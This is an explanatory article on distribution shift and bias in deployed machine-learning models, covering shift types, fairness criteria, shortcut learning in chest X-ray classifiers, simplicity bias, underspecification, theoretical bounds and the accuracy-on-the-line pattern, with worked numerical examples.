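# Out-of-distribution robustness and bias reduction in deployed AI models

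## What do distribution shift and systematic bias mean?

Out-of-distribution robustness is a model's ability to stay accurate on data that differ from its training data. Bias reduction means removing errors that consistently go in one direction or affect some people more than others. Both matter most once a model is in use. For example, hospitals run X-ray classifiers on patients from towns that supplied no training images, and speech recognisers have to process accents that were rare in their training recordings. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, as *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent* (2025) notes, but the two fields share a good deal of vocabulary and some mathematics.

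Most of that vocabulary comes from classification. A classifier takes an input X, such as a photograph or a blood sample, and predicts a label Y, such as "pedestrian" or "ill". The training distribution is the population of inputs and labels that the developers drew their training data from. Statisticians write it P(X, Y), the probability of each pairing of an input with a label. Data from the same population are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different population are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution shift is the difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use.

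### Why a random test split misses the shift

Developers usually split their data into three parts. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters on the training set, normally to minimize the average error. Developers use the validation set to make choices during development, such as how long to train and which version to keep. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate accuracy on new cases. In *Slicing Through Bias*, a study of chest X-ray classifiers, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used 60% of their images for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. They kept one image per patient so that nobody could appear in both training and test data, and they drew a new split ten times.

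A random split of this kind can detect a model that has memorised its examples, but not a distribution shift, because shuffling one pool of data puts the same hospitals, scanners and collection habits in both the training and test sets. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from sick patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected blood from university students instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones, diet or drinking habits, and a random test split would have shown high accuracy. The sick and healthy older men the test was meant for would not have differed in these ways.

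The usual remedy is to choose the test set by where its data came from. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) noted in *WILDS* that most widely used datasets drew training and test data from the same distribution. They assembled ten datasets that don't, including one that tests a tumour detector on a hospital absent from training. With ordinary training, accuracy on all ten was substantially lower out of distribution than in distribution, partly because they included only datasets with a clear drop. They also list real shifts that caused no appreciable loss, such as a change of location in object recognition for driving, so WILDS is poor evidence of how often shifts do harm.

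### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint probability P(X, Y) of inputs and labels can be factored in two ways. P(X) × P(Y|X) multiplies how common each input is by how likely each label is given that input. P(Y) × P(X|Y) multiplies how common each label is by how likely each input is given that label. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) used these factors to organize a literature that had several names for the same idea and used the same name for different ideas. The standard types of shift are defined by which factor changes and which stays the same.

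**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The contrast and brightness of the images change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. The model can still become less accurate because it only approximates P(Y|X), and its approximation is best where it had plenty of training examples.

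**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. During an outbreak in January, many more patients have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. The inputs look the same as before, but the right answers change. In the United States, for example, "coke" may mean one brand in one state and any fizzy drink in another. A translation or ordering system trained in one state would then misread the word in the other.

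Label shift and covariate shift are easy to confuse in practice. Lipton and colleagues give the example of predicting pneumonia only from whether a patient coughs. During an epidemic, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia, so P(Y|X) changes, and anyone who had assumed covariate shift would keep using the old, lower probability. As a rule of thumb, they consider label shift the more natural assumption when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift more natural when the input causes the label.

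Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if the label "cat" changed to "dog" while the pictures stayed the same, no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the change. The pure types of shift are still idealisations, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that neither covariate nor label shift alone is enough for common tasks. A new hospital, for example, may have different scanners, sicker patients and its own rules for recording a diagnosis, all at once.

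### New mixtures, new domains and adversaries

Koh and colleagues instead classify shifts by whether the model was trained on the same kind of data. They treat a population as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, regions or demographic groups, each with its own distribution and weight in the mixture. Under *subpopulation shift*, every test domain also occurs in the training data, and only the weights change. Under *domain generalisation*, the test domains are all new.

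Their satellite task, classifying land use from images, shows why a change in group proportions alone can matter. A model trained on several regions reached 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. Its average therefore depends on how many images come from each region, and an agency working only in Africa would get the lower figure. For this reason, researchers facing subpopulation shift usually report accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, whereas for new domains they usually report the average. The two kinds of shift can be hard to separate, since a hospital that supplied only a handful of training images is technically a known domain but in practice a new one.

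An adversarial attack differs from ordinary distribution shift because a person deliberately picks or alters an input to make the model get it wrong, for instance by changing an image's pixels in ways that people hardly notice. A new hospital differs from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the model, and the model makes errors there at some average rate. An attacker searches for the errors, so a model that is right 99 times in 100 may still fail on every input the attacker chooses. Attacks can also cause distribution shift over time. Spammers who rewrite their messages to get past a filter change the distribution of mail, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues count adversarial settings among the places where shift commonly appears.

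### A label shift in numbers

Suppose a screening model flags 80% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of people who do not (its specificity). Its developers tested it in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients had the disease. A general practice then adopts it for a population in which 2% have the disease.

Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, a model flags the same share of ill people as before, and the same share of healthy people. This is because the model's output depends on the label only through the input, and each group produces the same inputs as before. Only the number of people in each group changes.

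| Per 1,000 people | Clinic, 20% ill | General practice, 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 160 | 196 |
| All alarms | 320 | 212 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | about 7.5% |

Half of the alarms were correct in the clinic, but only about one in thirteen is correct in general practice. The share of correct alarms is 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of people who are ill. When p is small, false alarms from the healthy majority far outnumber the correct ones. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this drop, because it is 80% in both places. A model that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate in general practice.

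The same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate p, the share of patients who are ill, from the alarm rate. This is the core of the method that Lipton and colleagues propose. The alarm rate equals 0.2 + 0.6p, so a rate of 21.2% implies that p is 2%, and the practice needs no new diagnoses to work this out. The estimate depends on the label-shift assumption. If the practice's cheaper scanner also blurred the images, the 80% figures would no longer hold, and the calculation would give a wrong answer with no sign of an error.

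### Error rates and fairness criteria

The two columns of the table could also represent two groups of people in one city, with the disease ten times as common in one group as in the other. Whether the model is fair to both groups depends on which quantity should be equal across them.

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags, and equals one minus the specificity. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the condition whom the model misses, and equals one minus the sensitivity. In this example, both rates are 20% in both groups. A difference between two groups in an error rate like these is a fairness gap. What an error means depends on which outcome counts as "positive", as the textbook chapter *Classification* explains. In hiring, a false negative denies a good candidate a job, but when a model predicts loan default, a false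 negative lets a bad loan through.

*Equalised odds*, which the screening model satisfies, requires both error rates to be the same in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion and defines it as independence of the prediction from group membership, given the true outcome.

*Demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group, whatever the true outcomes. The screening model fails because it flags 32% of one group and 21.2% of the other. Hardt and colleagues consider this a poor test of fairness. A lender could pass it by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from the other, as long as the approval rates matched. A model that made no errors would also fail whenever the true rates differed between groups. Here, it would flag 20% of one group and 2% of the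 other.

*Calibration by group* applies to models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Among the people in each group who score 0.3, for example, 30% should turn out to have the condition, so that a score means the same thing in every group. The nearest equivalent for a yes-or-no model is that its alarms should be correct equally often in each group, and so should its all-clears. The screening model fails badly on alarms, which are correct 50% of the time in one group and 7.5% in the other.

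Critics and defenders of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, judged it by different criteria. Critics pointed to unequal error rates between Black and white defendants, while defenders replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) showed that both sides could be right, because no score can meet both criteria except in special cases. The same conflict arises when a model moves between populations.

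### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" is looser than any of these terms. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) considers an exact definition difficult because people use it in so many contexts, and *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) complains that many studies never say which meaning they intend. Three meanings matter for deployed models:

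- Systematic error: estimates that are off in a consistent direction. In statistics, bias is the expected value of an estimate minus the true value.
- Reliance on an irrelevant feature. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, and a *shortcut* is such a feature once a model has come to depend on it.
- Unequal errors between groups of people, that is, a fairness gap.

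One much-studied case involves all three. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. Many of the images that radiologists labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients already under treatment, and a model can score well by detecting the tube. Such a model would be least useful for undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

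Researchers usually measure such models by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites a model that scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) made the reliance on drains more pronounced by building a training set in which 75% of the pneumothorax images contained a drain and most of the others did not. After ordinary training, their network scored 0.23, much worse than chance, on the cases where the drain is misleading (collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one). The direction of the effect is clear, but the exact figure is uncertain because the test set held only 100 images and another classifier supplied the drain labels.

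The shortcut also produces systematic error. Kina and Petersen found that a second classifier was overconfident on images with drains and underconfident on images without. They attribute this to prevalence, the factor behind the screening example. If half the training images show a pneumothorax and drains follow the 75% pattern, then 75% of the images with a drain are positive, compared with 25% of those without. A model that matches these frequencies is calibrated for both groups on its training distribution. Once drains and disease are unrelated, the true figure is 50% for both groups, so the model's scores are too high for images with drains and too low for those without. These errors can cancel when averaged over all images, so checking only the overall average could miss them.

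Chest drains look like the main cause of the performance gap between men and women in pneumothorax models. Earlier work had found the gap even with equal numbers of each sex in training, which made anatomy a plausible cause. Olesen and colleagues noticed that in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, against 14.7% of the women. Their model was more confident whenever a drain was present, for either sex and whether or not the lung had collapsed. On a test set with the natural distribution of drains, the gap between the sexes was significant (p < 0.001). When they equalised the share of drains between men and women, it no longer was (p > 0.1). This doesn't prove that the gap disappeared, and they note that other illnesses were also unevenly spread.

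That second test also shows that these kinds of bias can occur separately. When drains were balanced between the sexes, the fairness gap almost disappeared, but the same model still relied on drains. Systematic error can also occur alone. Suppose a pneumothorax model ignores drains and gives accurate probabilities in a hospital where 20% of the patients it sees have the condition. In a hospital where 2% do, its probabilities will be too high for both men and women. Unequal errors can also occur without a shortcut. Larrazabal and colleagues, whose findings prompted the work on drains, showed that chest X-ray models did better on whichever sex made up more of the training data.

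Each cause needs a different fix. A model whose probabilities are too high everywhere needs recalibrating to the new prevalence, and a model trained on too few images of women needs more of them, but neither step would stop a model from relying on the tube. Olesen and colleagues warn against forcing results for men and women to match without knowing why they differ, which often closes the gap by making the model worse for the group it had served better.

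## Why does a model that passes its test fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), uses any feature that lowers the average error on the training data, whether or not the feature's link with the label holds elsewhere. The background of a photograph is the standard example.

Suppose a developer wants a model to tell cows from camels and has 1,000 photographs, half of each animal. In 950 of them, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. In the other 50, the backgrounds are swapped. Some animals are far away or half hidden, so a rule based on the animal itself is right 90% of the time, whatever the background. The test set comes from the same source and has the same proportions.

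| Test images | Background rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 95% | 90% |
| Backgrounds assigned at random | 50% | 90% |
| Link reversed (background agrees in 50 of 1,000) | 5% | 90% |
| Only the images where the background misleads | 0% | 90% |

Anyone choosing by test score would pick the background rule, because it makes half as many errors on photographs from this source. The test set includes images on which the rule always fails, but only 50 in every 1,000.

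Combining the two cues doesn't help. If misreadings of the animal are unrelated to the background, the cues disagree on 140 of the 1,000 images. The background is right on 95 of those and the animal on 45, so the most accurate rule follows the background every time. A million more photographs from the same source wouldn't change this. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that a model with the lowest possible error on the whole training distribution can be nearly perfect there and still fail once the link between label and background changes.

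### The chest drain that gave away collapsed lungs

Chest drains, which mark treated cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), are a well-known shortcut of this kind. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) trained a reproduction of CheXNet, a prominent chest X-ray classifier, on a public collection of 112,120 images. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

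The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a chest drain or not, and 80% had one. When the model flagged a collapsed lung, it was correct 90% of the time for cases with drains and 60% for cases without. Its overall AUROC of 0.87 mostly reflected its performance on treated patients, whose condition is usually benign, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

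*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found the same pattern when it tested CheXNet on other X-rays. The model did poorly on collapsed lungs without tubes, whatever the size of the collapse, and improved notably as the share of cases with tubes rose.

In principle, the model could have learned to detect pneumothorax without relying on the drain. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems whose developers excluded every image with a drain and marked the diseased area in the rest. Both systems exceeded an AUROC of 0.94. The images and labels differed from CheXNet's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they show that a network can learn to recognize the disease itself.

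Newer models still show signs of the problem. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a model trained on both X-rays and medical text. Its AUROC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). However, among healthy lungs it was more confident when a drain was present, and this difference appeared only in the network's later layers, where earlier work had found that small, localised shortcuts emerge. The drain labels for the healthy lungs are a weakness of the study, because another classifier supplied them and three of the five images that the researchers inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain". More broadly, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports models that do well on average but perform very poorly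 on particular diagnoses.

### Simplicity bias

In the cow example the shortcut was the more accurate cue, but networks also take shortcuts that are no more accurate than the alternative. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label. Five networks averaged 97.6% accuracy on test digits with the same pairing of colours and labels, and 0.3% when the pairing changed. They didn't need the colour, because networks can read plain digits by shape almost perfectly.

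*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits Geirhos and colleagues with naming this "shortcut learning" in 2020. It also gives the example of BERT, an early language model that used surface cues such as shared words, rather than meaning, to judge whether one sentence followed from another.

One cause is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. They built images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the images well, since a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Networks trained on the pairs reached 100%. Shuffling the photographs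 didn't change their answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, a simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, and several complex features predicted it every time. The networks ignored the complex features and scored about 95%, even though using them would have raised the ordinary test score. When the simple feature was removed from the data, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Neither averaging several networks nor training on adversarial examples removed the bias toward the simple feature. The datasets were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the results hold more widely.

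Models fail on unfamiliar inputs partly because of how they learn. Gradient descent changes a model's weights in many small steps, and a training example has more influence on a step the more wrong the model is about it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small network on a task whose correct answer depends on whether two input values match, so neither value is useful alone. A third value agrees with the answer in almost every example.

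The weight on this third value grows exponentially fast. Soon the network predicts the majority of examples correctly and with high confidence. Those examples then barely affect the weights, so the network almost stops learning the true pattern. As the number of input values grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough data for the network to learn the true pattern if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero. When the share is constant, early evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true pattern but does not forget the shortcut.

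A network's choice of features depends on how reliably they predict the label as well as how easily the network can extract them, according to work cited in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026). In experiments from *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), where simple features worked only for some subgroups, networks still made some use of the complex ones.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) express the trade-off as description length, which is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the number needed to correct its errors. Correcting a rule that is wrong on 5% of images takes about 0.29 bits per image, so a flawless rule that takes 10,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total only above roughly 35,000 images. On this account, more data can lead a network to abandon a shortcut if the alternative is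 more accurate. It can't do so in the cow example, because the animal rule makes more errors than the shortcut.

Simplicity bias can also produce unequal errors between groups of people. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found unequal errors even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples were more complex for the model than another's. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that no generic solution to the bias is known. It proposes training repeatedly, each time blocking the directions the network used most so that the network has to find new features.

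### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found that models still fail on tasks where neither of the explanations given so far applies. In these tasks, the feature that stands for the animal's shape predicts the label perfectly with a straight boundary, while the feature that stands for the background is only partly reliable. The models used the background anyway, and the researchers traced this to two kinds of imbalance, or skew, in the training data.

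The *geometric skew* arises from the size of the weights a model needs to fit its training examples. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent moves towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still put every training example on the right side by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more examples requires larger weights, perhaps because larger samples contain harder cases. The max-margin classifier therefore fits 950 of the 1,000 photographs by background and only the remaining 50 by shape, because this takes smaller weights than fitting all 1,000 by shape.

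The weight a model gives the background provably lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1, where r is the size of the weights needed to fit the minority examples by shape, divided by the size needed to fit all examples by shape. If r is 0.01, the background's weight is at least 0.8. Swapping the background then shifts the model's score by at least 1.6, twice that weight, which is enough to turn an example with a margin of 1 into an error. As r approaches 1, the upper limit falls to zero, so the background stops affecting the score.

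The *statistical skew* arises because training stops after a finite time. In a dataset with only four kinds of image (cow or camel, on grass or sand) and no hard cases, the max-margin classifier ignores the background, but gradient descent takes extremely long to reach it. At the start the model is about equally wrong on every image, so the first steps push the background weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of images on which the background agrees with the label. If p is 0.95, this push is 0.9, compared with 1 for the shape weight. Later steps could undo this, but they shrink as the errors shrink. The background's relative influence falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving its influence after 1,000 steps takes about a million.

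To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying doesn't change the geometry, yet the networks relied more on the spurious feature. Linear models on these tasks didn't rely on that feature at all when neither skew was present. The researchers expect further causes in deep networks on real tasks.

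### Equal test scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so the training data alone doesn't determine the failure. A training procedure is *underspecified* when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details then determine which of these models the developer gets.

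Models that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions about conditions the data don't cover. In a standard epidemic model, infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a patient stays infectious. Early data therefore determine only this difference, not β and D separately. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and under 5% in the second.

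Deep networks have the same problem on a larger scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They were then given stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check a particular requirement. On heavily pixelated images, the copies averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's standard test score did not usefully predict its score on these images. A much larger model with far more training data was more accurate throughout, but its copies still varied about 20 times as much on low-contrast images as on the standard test.

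The same happened with models meant for clinics. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Social bias also varied among 100 versions of a BERT model that D'Amour and colleagues made to rate how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to repeat the stress tests, even if the data and code are unchanged.

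### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new place. They call the training distribution the source and the new one the target:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

- **Source error** is the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong on the training distribution.
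- **Divergence** measures how different the inputs are. Take any two classifiers that the method could have produced and compare how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest such gap, and estimating it takes no labels.
- **The sampling term**, 4√((2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), allows for estimating the divergence from only m unlabelled examples of each distribution. Here v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available classifiers are, and the whole bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
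- **λ** is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single available classifier achieves. If it is large, no classifier works well in both places.

In the cow example, suppose that only the two rules are available, the backgrounds are reversed, and there are enough data to ignore the sampling term. The rules disagree on 14% of source images and 86% of target images, so half the divergence is 0.72. The animal rule has the lowest combined error, 0.10 + 0.10, so λ is 0.20. The bound for the background rule is 0.05 + 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.97, and its true error is 0.95. The bound for the animal rule is 1.02, which is no limit because an error rate can't exceed 1, and its true error is 0.10. The bound covers the worst case, so it doesn't distinguish the rule that fails from the one that holds. Computing λ also requires labels from the new place.

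Every method has to make some assumption to classify unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that all 1,000 training photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, and that the new, unlabelled ones show cows on sand and camels on grass. The training data would be identical whether the labels named the animal or the habitat, so any answer a method gives for a new photograph is right under one interpretation and wrong under the other. The method's error rates under the two interpretations therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

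*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) turned this argument into a proof that covers any learning method without labels from the new distribution. Assuming covariate shift isn't enough, because keeping the same labels for familiar inputs doesn't determine the labels of new ones. Also assuming that either the divergence or λ is small isn't enough either; a guarantee needs both to be small. Reweighting the training data to resemble the new inputs is unreliable too, since it fixes a classifier in one of the paper's examples and breaks it in another that looks almost the same to the learner.

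Yi and colleagues assume that only the link between background and label changes, while the proportions of the labels and how each animal looks on each background stay the same. They prove that a model has the same error under every such shift if, for a given label, its output doesn't depend on the background. The animal rule meets this condition, which is why it scores 90% in every row of the table. The guarantee doesn't apply if the new photographs come from a blurrier camera or show an unfamiliar breed of cow.

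## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on unfamiliar data?

The theoretical bounds allow almost any result on new data, but measured results have been much more regular. Models that are more accurate on a familiar test set are usually more accurate on a shifted one too, and the relationship is often close to a straight line. If this always held, developers could improve a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data just by raising its ordinary test score. Researchers disagree about how far the pattern extends, and about whether the tests that produced it could have detected a model's reliance on a shortcut.

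### The rebuilt ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by the object they show. For almost ten years, researchers had compared models on the same held-out images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website at around the same time, and paid online workers to pick out those that matched each label, using the original instructions. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny pictures.

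Every model lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Yet the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet stayed in 64th place and the leader slipped to third. A simple formula fits the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Models gained about 1.11 points on the new test for each point gained on the old one. This is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning had fitted the models to quirks of the old test images, because the most recent models would then have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had widened the gap between old and new scores by about the same amount for every model. Sampling error, about one point for 10,000 images, was too small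 to explain the drop in accuracy.

They mainly suspected a subtle difference in the images themselves. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its class, then built three test sets of correctly labelled images, each with a different average share.

| Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
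|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images moved the average score by about 14 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks newer than AlexNet. A test score therefore depends partly on how the test's makers chose the images. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) similarly traced much of the accuracy loss on shifted test sets to a larger share of images that models easily confuse with another class.

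### From one test to a general pattern

Recht and colleagues also offered a simple account of why the ranking survived. In it, each model has a skill s, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying the inverse function, Φ⁻¹, to an accuracy puts it on the *probit* scale. A test that is harder by a fixed amount lowers every model by the same distance on that scale. If the spread of difficulty also changes, the models still fall on a straight line when their probit accuracies on the two tests are plotted against each other.

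The real figures come close to this. On the probit scale, accuracy fell by 0.36 for the leading model, 0.31 for AlexNet, and 0.32 for a method from before deep networks, which dropped from 35.1% to 24.1%. Recht and colleagues present the account as an illustration, not as the true cause.

*Accuracy on the line* is the pattern in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, with the two accuracies lying close to a line when plotted against each other. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this pattern on more than 3,000 trained models and many kinds of shift. Some of the new test sets were reproductions like the rebuilt ImageNet, while others held satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. A straight line on the probit scale explained 99.6% of the variation between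 models on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% on the satellite images.

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating in-distribution performance to out-of-distribution performance, but not off it. Simple methods such as logistic regression followed the same line as deep networks. Miller and colleagues concluded that improving in-distribution performance reliably improves out-of-distribution performance, but left open whether this is the best way to improve it.

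They also found exceptions. In a tumour-detection task, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. On the wildlife photographs, the line explained only 54% of the variation among models trained from scratch, and models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line.

Even when accuracy on familiar data strongly predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data, it can be a poor guide for choosing between models with nearly equal scores. On the original ImageNet test, the first- and fourth-placed models were 0.4 points apart. On the rebuilt test, both scored 72.2%, and the model that had been fourth ranked first. This relationship is also between accuracy scores, so fairness gaps between groups may not follow it.

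When models' accuracies on familiar and new data follow a line, developers can estimate accuracy on the new data without labeling it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on familiar data and on new data. If these agreement rates lie on a line, the models' accuracies should lie on nearly the same line, so a developer can use it to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data.

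### Effective robustness

The line makes it harder to claim that a method has improved robustness. A new technique may raise accuracy on shifted data only because it made the model better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined *effective robustness* as accuracy on shifted data beyond what the standard score predicts:

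ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracy on the standard and shifted tests, and β is the line fitted to ordinary models. Taori and colleagues fit β on a rescaled axis, but this example uses the simpler formula for the rebuilt ImageNet. A model that scores 72.3% on the original test should score 1.11 × 72.3 − 20.2, or about 60%, on the new one. If it scores 68%, its effective robustness is the difference, 8 points.

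That figure alone doesn't show that the method helped. Suppose the developer produced this model by modifying one that scored 80% on the original test and, as the line predicts, 68.6% on the new one. The modified model is 8 points above the line, but it gets slightly fewer of the new images right than the original model did. Taori and colleagues call the change in accuracy on shifted data *relative robustness*, and argue that a useful method should improve both this and the model's height above the line.

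On one test that takes the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points.

In tests of 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, most techniques for improving robustness did not help with natural changes in the images. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but most of the drop in accuracy remained.

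### Where higher accuracy means worse results

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested a more diverse selection of models and found that the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data does not hold for every real dataset. Some datasets show other patterns, including inverse ones, in which models that do better on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data.

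The cow and camel example shows how this can happen. Suppose several models differ only in how often they classify by the background instead of the animal, and each does so on a random set of images.

| Share of images judged by background | Original source (background agrees with label in 95%) | Mild shift (agrees in 92%) | Reversed (agrees in 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One fifth | 91% | 90.4% | 73% |
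| Three fifths | 93% | 91.2% | 39% |
| All | 95% | 92% | 5% |

When the link is reversed, each point gained on the original source costs 17 points on the new data.

Errors in the training labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits whose colour partly predicted the label, with some labels wrong. Among models trained until they fitted even the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy in distribution tended to have lower accuracy out of distribution. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean or training stopped earlier.

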